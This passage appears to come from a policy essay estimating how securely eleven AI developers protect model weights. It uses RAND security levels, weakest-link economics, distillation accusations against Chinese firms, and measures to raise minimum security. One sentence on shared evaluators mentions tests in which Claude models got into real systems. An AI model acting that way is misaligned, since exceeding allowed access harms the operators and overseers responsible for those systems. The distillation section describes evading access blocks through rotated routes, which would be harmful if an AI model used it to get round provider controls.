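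The newer estimate comes from the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), which puts frontier companies broadly at SL3 but does not explain the basis for this. It notes that some companies have controls closer to SL4, such as Anthropic's rule that only approved programs may run. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data is only a step toward SL4, because the company enforces it in the network and SL4 requires it to be enforced in hardware. The essay finds some signs of similar measures at OpenAI, but fewer public details.

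Two different people made these estimates informally, so they do not prove that security improved by half a level in two years. SL3 may also be too high. It is supposed to stop insiders, but Anthropic's standard makes an exception for employees who can get access to the weights. The essay says that Anthropic's lapses in the spring of 2026 show "a low baseline security posture", which is hard to reconcile with SL3 unless the company guards its weights much better than everything else.

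Neither estimate covers Chinese developers, for which no comparable public estimate seems to exist.

### An estimate for each developer

The levels in the next table are rough judgments from public evidence, and no developer has confirmed them. Each level indicates the strongest class of attackers who would probably fail to steal the developer's most valuable unpublished weights. A developer at 2.5 meets most of SL3's requirements but still has gaps that a crime syndicate or an insider could use. A strict reading of RAND's scale would put many developers lower, because one neglected copy of the weights is enough to fail a level.

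The estimates follow these steps:

1. Leading Western developers start at SL2 to SL3, as in the direct estimates.
2. No developer goes above 3.5, because none has shown that it meets SL4.
3. Specific controls on the weights raise a range. This helps Anthropic most.
4. Public lapses lower the bottom of a range by at most half a level. xAI is the clearest case.
5. Developers that probably have only a few dozen security staff stop at 2.5, since such a team would struggle to run an insider program as well as everything else.
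6. Silence widens a range.

For Chinese developers, the levels describe protection against criminals and foreign governments. None of these developers would have much protection against an order from the Chinese state.

| Developer | Estimated level | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.5 to 3.5 | Recommends SL2+ for most dangerous abilities; very large security organization; missed Ding's uploads for 19 months | Medium |
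| Anthropic | 2.5 to 3.5 | Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data; exception for some insiders; many hosts | Medium |
| OpenAI | 2 to 3.5 | Isolated networks and a promise of better encryption; little detail on who can reach the weights | Medium |
| Meta | 2 to 3 | Large security organization; few written measures | Low |
| Alibaba | 2 to 3 | Large security staff and its own cloud; no public standard for weights | Low |
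| ByteDance | 2 to 3 | Its own cloud; said a hostile intern could not affect its main models | Low |
| xAI | 1.5 to 3 | Says it encrypts weights; missed a warning and repeated mistakes | Low |
| Z.ai | 1.5 to 2.5 | Reports a duty roster and drills; installs models at customers' sites | Low |
| DeepSeek | 1 to 2.5 | Small staff and its own clusters; basic mistake with a database, quickly corrected | Low |
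| Moonshot | 1 to 2.5 | Small staff; rents computing power; almost nothing public on security | Low |
| Mistral | 1 to 2.5 | A model leaked in January 2024; no public framework, although it promised one at a summit in Seoul that year | Low |

Medium confidence means roughly a 75 percent chance that the true level lies within the range, and low confidence means about 60 percent. Google's range would be lower if it were based only on the company's framework. But Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had put in place every safeguard the framework requires for the risks it has detected, and it says its security may exceed its own recommendations.

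The middle of the range is 3 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic and 1.75 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, a gap of one and a quarter levels. The gap could be as large as two and a half levels if the best protected developer is at the top of its range and the worst at the bottom, or zero if the best is at the bottom and the worst at the top, since both would then be at 2.5. The estimates therefore cannot support a confident ranking, and Alibaba, for example, could well be ahead of OpenAI.

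### What the gap means in attackers' budgets

The levels are not evenly spaced. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who created the scale for RAND, gave each class of attackers a maximum budget for one operation, so the gap between two levels can be expressed in dollars.

| Comparison | Budget the weaker developer should withstand | Budget the stronger developer should withstand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
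| SL1 and SL2 | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10 |
| SL2 and SL3 | $10,000 | $1 million | 100 |
| SL3 and SL4 | $1 million | $10 million | 10 |
| SL1 and SL3 | $1,000 | $1 million | 1,000 |
| SL2 and SL4 | $10,000 | $10 million | 1,000 |

A gap of one level can therefore mean a 10-fold or 100-fold difference in cost, depending on which levels it separates. The gap among the 11 developers probably runs from slightly below SL2 to about SL3, which includes the 100-fold step.

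These budgets are upper limits for whole classes of attackers, not estimates of what it would cost to steal a particular model. A researcher who already has access to the weights may need only a hard drive. A criminal with a state's budget also couldn't buy some of the state's abilities, such as legally intercepting a company's messages. The ratios are best read as orders of magnitude.

### Resources vary more than protection

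The gap in resources is probably much larger than the gap in protection. Anthropic may have about 275 security staff, if security staff still make up the same share of its workforce as in 2025. Google can draw on a far larger organization, but the two companies' estimated protection ranges are identical. Alibaba could support thousands of security staff, but its range is slightly lower than Anthropic's. This pattern arises partly because Anthropic has published more about its controls than Alibaba has.

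Diminishing returns help narrow the gap. A developer's first ten security specialists can introduce multifactor authentication, cancel old keys and remove unnecessary permissions. Later hires work on rarer and more difficult attacks. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's whole budget. By comparison, Anthropic had 5.2 percent of its staff in security roles in May 2025. Ladish also thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. Rich developers therefore tend to stop at a level that some poorer competitors can also reach, as Google did, citing "costs to innovation".

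The other cause is the size of the attack surface. Ladish lists what a frontier developer has to secure: laptops, email and chat, the machines that collect training data, the training clusters, the code, the services for customers, and all the outside software these depend on. A large company has more of all of these, so its bigger security team has more systems to protect. The chipmaker Nvidia was wealthy but was still breached in 2022, when the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code and the login details of 71,000 employees. According to Ladish, the group got in by deceiving people and did not need unknown software flaws.

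A simple example shows how much these two effects can shrink a gap. In the earlier calculation, Alibaba could support about 6,800 security staff and MiniMax, a startup outside the table, about 20, a ratio of 341 to 1. If each additional level takes ten times as many people, Alibaba would be about 2.5 levels ahead (log₁₀ 341) if all its security staff protected its models. If only 68 of them did, the ratio would be 3.4 to 1, and Alibaba would be about half a level ahead. Between SL2 and SL3, half a level means that an attacker needs roughly ten times the budget, a much smaller difference than the 341-fold difference in staff.

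The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each level took only three times as many people as the one before, the same 68 would give Alibaba a lead of about 1.1 levels, and attackers would need well over 100 times the budget. Its lead in protection would still be slightly smaller than its lead in staff.

The claim that resources vary more than protection is well supported when resources are measured by staff and protection by the number of security levels, but much less so when both are measured in money. Alibaba's research budget is only about 57 times MiniMax's, while attackers' budgets differ a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3.

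### How the gap looks to different attackers

In RAND's scheme, an SL3 developer should withstand operations that cost up to $1 million, and an SL2 developer should withstand those that cost up to $10,000. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states can cost up to $1 billion and would probably succeed against either developer, and an amateur with $500 would probably fail against both. The gap therefore matters most for the attackers in between, such as professional hackers, crime syndicates and industrial spies.

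Suppose, for illustration, that a crime syndicate has a 60 percent chance of stealing weights from a developer at SL2 and a 10 percent chance at SL3. Suppose also that the most capable state has a 95 percent chance at SL2 and an 85 percent chance at SL3. The developer at SL2 is then six times as likely as the one at SL3 to lose its weights to the syndicate, but only about 1.1 times as likely to lose them to the state.

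The difference still matters somewhat against a state. Ladish thinks advanced state attackers can get into almost any target, but that doing so is expensive. Each time they use an unknown software flaw, somebody may discover and repair it, and finding a replacement can cost millions of dollars, so they have to choose their targets with some care. Better security could persuade a state to wait, or force it to use methods that the developer is more likely to notice.

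The middle of the scale also matters for developers' claims about their security. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. All four say their security would stop extremists from stealing the weights, but according to the essay, some do not claim to be secure against hacker groups. Extremists with little technical skill could buy stolen weights from such hackers, so a developer that can stop only extremists has not ruled out the danger.

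### What would narrow the ranges

A few facts about each developer would narrow the table considerably:

- Google could disclose how many people can read the Gemini weights, and whether one of them can do so alone. That would help to show whether it is closer to SL2 or SL3.
- OpenAI could say who holds the encryption keys, and which attackers it expects to stop.
- Anthropic could disclose how long a thief would need to copy a full model under its limit on outgoing data, and which sites hold its unreleased models.
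- DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral could publish any standard at all for protecting weights, including the number of people responsible for it.

Some of these facts might help an attacker. A thief who knew the exact transfer limit, for example, would know how slowly to copy the weights. An independent auditor could confirm, without publishing the limit, that copying would take at least two weeks.

Tests would be more informative than statements. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be at SL2 or SL3. A hired team with the budget of a crime syndicate would get the weights 80 percent of the time at SL2 and 20 percent at SL3. If the team fails, the chance that the developer is at SL3 rises from 50 to 80 percent. If a second, independent team also fails, it rises to 94 percent. In the earlier example, a public lapse changed the estimate for the weights by only about seven percentage points.

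The test result would be much less informative if the developer chose a weak team or excluded its most exposed systems, so outsiders would need someone independent to check the test's conditions. Of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues read, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's described a substantive outside check on whether security measures were sufficient, and each scored only 25 percent for it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits in which outside experts see confidential information and publish their conclusions. The audits would cover four kinds of risk, one of which is theft of models and user data. The paper defines four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far people can trust an audit, not how secure the developer is. A thorough audit could therefore establish with high confidence that a developer is only at SL2.

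Current practice reaches AAL-1 at best. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4 they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. AAL-2 audits would probably narrow most ranges in the table above to about half a level. By interviewing staff and reading access records, an auditor can find out whether a second person has to approve access to the weights, even without ruling out every possible deception.

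An audit result also goes out of date. If Anthropic passed an audit in March and began running an unreleased model at a new host in April, the result would not cover the new copies. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and they want new reviews after major changes or serious incidents.

Audits would be most informative for the developers with the widest ranges, but those developers may be the least likely to agree to them. A Chinese startup might not be willing or allowed to show its defenses to a foreign auditor, and foreign governments might not trust a Chinese auditor. Both sides might accept a jointly chosen auditor from a third country who publishes only a short conclusion, but no developer has publicly tried this.

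## Why the least protected developer matters to everyone

If several developers hold equally capable models, a criminal who wants one only has to steal it from the least protected developer, however strong security is at the others. The gap between the best and worst protected developers, roughly one RAND level, therefore matters to the public as well as to the developers and their customers.

### The lowest dyke

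Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Jack Hirshleifer described it in 1983 with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, an example Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each islander builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. Once the sea rises above the lowest dyke, the whole island floods, so extra height elsewhere is wasted.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the idea to computer security. In his model, participant i spends effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains vᵢ if the system holds. The probability P that it holds depends only on the smallest effort, so with two participants each one's expected payoff is

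P(min(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

If one participant puts more effort into security than the other, the extra effort costs money and adds no protection. Each therefore matches the other's effort, up to the level it would have chosen for itself, and the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost limits the reliability of the whole system. If costs differ, reliability tends to fall as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a participant for whom security is expensive.

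Suppose x units of effort give a reliability of P = 1 − e^(−x), and each unit costs 1. A developer that gains 100 from security would choose enough effort for 99 percent reliability, while one that gains only 5 would stop at 80 percent. Because the less protected developer limits the reliability they both get, the result is 80 percent, although about 98 percent would be best for the two combined. Reaching 98 percent would require each to spend about 2.4 units more, but the first developer would gain 18 units, so it could pay for both increases and still benefit.

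Google accepts the same logic in its safety framework, which says that the company's measures would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Under the framework, a model's security may be adequate if it matches that of comparable AI models, which is close to what Varian's model predicts.

Experiments give some grounds for optimism. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, as theory predicts, because a participant who shirks also loses his own protection. AI developers have less reason to avoid free riding, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on strangers. They also know little about each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*,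 show that when contributors know only their own costs, even the best outcome of voluntary effort is inefficient.

Brooks objects that an islander can protect himself by building a dyke around all of his own land, including the border with his neighbor. Developers can protect their commercial secrets in the same way. If thieves copy a competitor's weights, Gemini's weights are still secret and Google keeps its lead. But Google's security doesn't protect the public from the stolen model, which criminals could use against anyone. The weakest-link argument is therefore much stronger for harm to the public than for a developer's own losses.

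### An example with five developers

The following numbers are illustrative. Five developers hold comparable models, and their risks of theft in a given year are 2, 5, 5, 10 and 30 percent, independently of each other. The chance that thieves steal at least one model is then

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 44 percent

| Change | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
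| Halve the lowest risk, from 2% to 1% | 44% |
| Halve all four of the lower risks | 37% |
| Halve the highest risk, from 30% to 15% | 32% |
| Cut the highest risk to 10% | 28% |

Halving the least protected developer's risk reduces the overall risk more than halving the risks of all the other developers together. It is probably also cheaper, because a badly protected developer can start with basic measures such as cancelling old keys.

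The true risks may be much lower. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the chance of a theft were 44 percent each year, there would be only a 17 percent chance of three years without one, although some thefts may have gone undiscovered. The comparison does not depend on the exact level of risk. If every risk were a tenth as large, the total would be 5.1 percent, and halving the highest risk would cut it to 3.7 percent.

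The assumption of independence matters more. A thief who knew which developer was weakest would attack only that one. The risk would then be 30 percent, and improvements at the other four would make no difference. If the weakest developer cut its risk to 5 percent, the thief would attack the next weakest instead, and the overall risk would fall only to that developer's 10 percent.

### When the weakest developer's model is worth stealing

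A badly guarded model adds to the danger only if it has capabilities that criminals cannot already get elsewhere. They can already get at least the capabilities of open-weight models.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ by subject. The research organization Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open models lagged by an average of four months on its general index of ability, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated three months.

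The lag seems to be longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found them about as capable as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

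Stealing a closed frontier model would therefore put a thief roughly four to seven months ahead of someone who waits for a comparable open one. In the five-developer example, the chance of at least one theft within six months is about 25 percent. But developers keep releasing better models, so thieves always have something new to steal. The four-to-seven-month estimate also compares only released models, and a thief might prefer an unreleased one.

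This changes which developers matter most. DeepSeek is near the bottom of the estimates of protection, but it publishes its best models, so stealing one would usually give a criminal only a short head start. Developers with doubtful security and a closed model near the frontier, such as xAI, are more worrying. Z.ai may be another until it publishes GLM-5.4, as may Moonshot with its unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the 30 percent developer in the example had a model no better than an open one, it could be left out of the calculation. The other four would have a combined risk of about 20 percent, and the one at 10 percent would be the least protected.

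Which developer an attacker targets also depends on what the attacker wants. Extortionists may be satisfied with any valuable model, and a terrorist group may need only one that is good enough. But a state that wants the best model has to attack the company that holds it, even if other companies are less well protected. A state that wants to sabotage a particular developer or learn its training methods also has to attack that developer.

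Varian's analysis of attackers suggests why the best protected developers cannot relax their security. If an attack takes too much effort for what the attacker would gain, he gives up, and the defender only has to do enough to keep him away. If the attacker gains more for his effort than the defender does, the defender has to spend as much as it can and still faces an attack. For Google, a crime syndicate may be the first kind of attacker, while a leading state with hundreds of skilled hackers is more likely to be the second. Spending on the weakest developer is therefore the better way to reduce the risk from criminals, but it does little to protect a model that only one company has.

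### Copying a model without stealing it

Distillation gives a competitor another way to obtain some of a model's ability. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

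According to the agencies, the companies reach the models through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If one route is blocked, their software switches to another. They also test the models' answers for signs that an American developer has deliberately made them worse.

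The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way.

At least one part of the agencies' account is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged several campaigns into one list. The mismatch does not refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to treat the details with care.

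China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It defended distillation as a neutral and common technique and said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also accused some American developers of abusing their market position through geographic restrictions and other "unfair terms", as Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

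If the accusations of distillation are broadly right, a competitor may have little need to steal weights. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $100,000, a tenth of the maximum budget in RAND's OC3 class. Distillation also carries less legal risk than a break-in. But it copies only part of a model's ability, and the competitor still has to train its own model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that for this reason Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us". That is too strong, because a company can combine distilled data with its own research. Still, a distilled copy usually starts out behind the original.

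Terrorists and most criminals cannot distill a frontier model, because they lack the chips and engineers to train one. But if a Chinese developer distills a closed American model and publishes the result, they and anyone else could then download a model with some of the original's ability within months, even if the original's weights were perfectly guarded.

Protection against distillation depends on the seller that checks its customers least. If OpenAI blocks an account but a reseller offers the same model without asking who is buying, the block achieves little. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists possible signs of distillation, such as accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits.

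The agencies also suggest altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, or quietly sending their requests to a weaker model. Mistakes would harm honest customers. For example, a hospital that runs an automated program all night might look suspicious and receive worse answers without being told.

Flaws in the service itself can undo such precautions. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let researchers move a model's reasoning traces to another model. Moving traces this way could make distillation cheaper.

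### Suppliers that several developers share

Competing developers often use the same outside companies. Mercor, for example, was supplying OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when it was breached. Sharing a supplier makes the developers' risks less independent, and the best protected developer has the most to lose from this.

Suppose one supplier holds copies of all five models in the earlier example, and thieves have a 5 percent chance per year of stealing all five from it. The chance of at least one theft rises only from 44 to 47 percent, but the best protected developer's own risk more than triples, from 2 to 6.9 percent. The chance that all five models are stolen in one year rises from about 1 in 670,000 to slightly more than 1 in 20.

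Few suppliers hold weights, and most that do are cloud companies. Evaluation companies are a less obvious shared weak point. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models and carries out simulated attacks, security assessments and audits for frontier developers and governments, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator may get access to a model before its release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A company that assesses security also learns where its customers' defenses are weak. Anyone who stole its reports on several developers might find flaws that none of them had fixed yet.

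An evaluator's mistakes can cause harm even when nobody steals anything, as in the tests in which Claude models got into real systems. If an evaluator uses the same setup for several customers, one wrong setting can affect all of them.

Shared evaluators can also improve security at the least protected developers. An evaluator that finds a weakness at one developer can check for it at the next without revealing where it first saw it. This could give small developers expertise they could not afford to hire. Because an evaluator holds reports on several developers, it should meet at least the security standard of its most demanding customer, keep each customer's reports separate and delete them when it no longer needs them.

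### Ways to raise the minimum

Several kinds of measures could improve the security of the least protected developers, but most would work better in the United States than in China.

| Measure | What it could change | Could it reach Chinese developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Common technical standards | Give small teams a list of what to do | Yes, if they or their government adopt them |
| Legal duties | Make neglect expensive | Mainly through Chinese law |
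| Shared threat intelligence | Warn several developers about the same attack | Public warnings could; secret ones almost certainly not |
| Questions from legislators | Bring facts into the open | Barely, if the legislators are American |
| Public money | Pay for security that has little commercial benefit | Only from the Chinese government |

RAND's SL3 controls are public, so a startup in Beijing could follow them, but publishing a standard does not make anyone adopt it. Varian's model has many possible stable outcomes because each participant will match whatever low level it expects from the other. A public standard helps by giving everyone the same higher level to expect, and independent audits would help more by showing who has reached it.

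Varian's results also apply to liability law. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm whenever its security failed, however careful it had been. But a second developer that could expect full compensation from the first would have no reason to protect its own model, and in a weakest-link system that would weaken security for everyone. A negligence rule works better, because a developer pays only if it fell short of a level of care set by law. SL3 could serve as that level for closed models near the frontier. Legislators would have to revise it as attacks improve, and inspectors would need enough access to check that developers had put the controls into practice.

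Foreign governments could apply such a rule to Chinese companies that sell access to closed models in their countries, but they would have trouble inspecting servers in China. They would have even less influence over a developer whose model people download. China already imposes general security duties and could add specific ones for model weights. Its proposed export licenses would give officials another reason to do so, since licensing would do little to control exports if thieves could take the weights abroad.

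Gekker and colleagues interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked sharing threat information and incident reports sixth for cost-effectiveness and second for importance, behind only a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations, including audits and standards for simulated attacks. Irregular has a less obvious commercial interest in information sharing.

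The same paper proposes that the government share classified intelligence with AI developers and invest in protections that a single company could not justify. The US government is very unlikely to share secrets with companies it has just accused of copying American models. But it could still publish warnings about flaws in widely used software, which both American and Chinese developers could act on.

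Legislators can question companies by letter, as Representative Ro Khanna did in September 2026, faster than they can pass a law. A single member of Congress cannot force a company to answer, and a company that answers can stay vague. Questions are most useful when they are about specific facts, such as who can read the weights. American legislators could also question American cloud companies that host Chinese models, but that would reveal little about how the developers protect their unreleased weights in China.

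Talks between the two governments may be the only way to agree on a minimum security level for both countries. In its reply to the US agencies, the Commerce Ministry said China was willing to discuss AI risks with the United States in a dialogue the two leaders had already agreed to hold. But each government may want its spies to be able to break into the other's developers. An agreement limited to SL3 would partly avoid this problem. It would help keep powerful models from criminals and dishonest employees, which both governments should want, without requiring either to help the other defend against its own spies.
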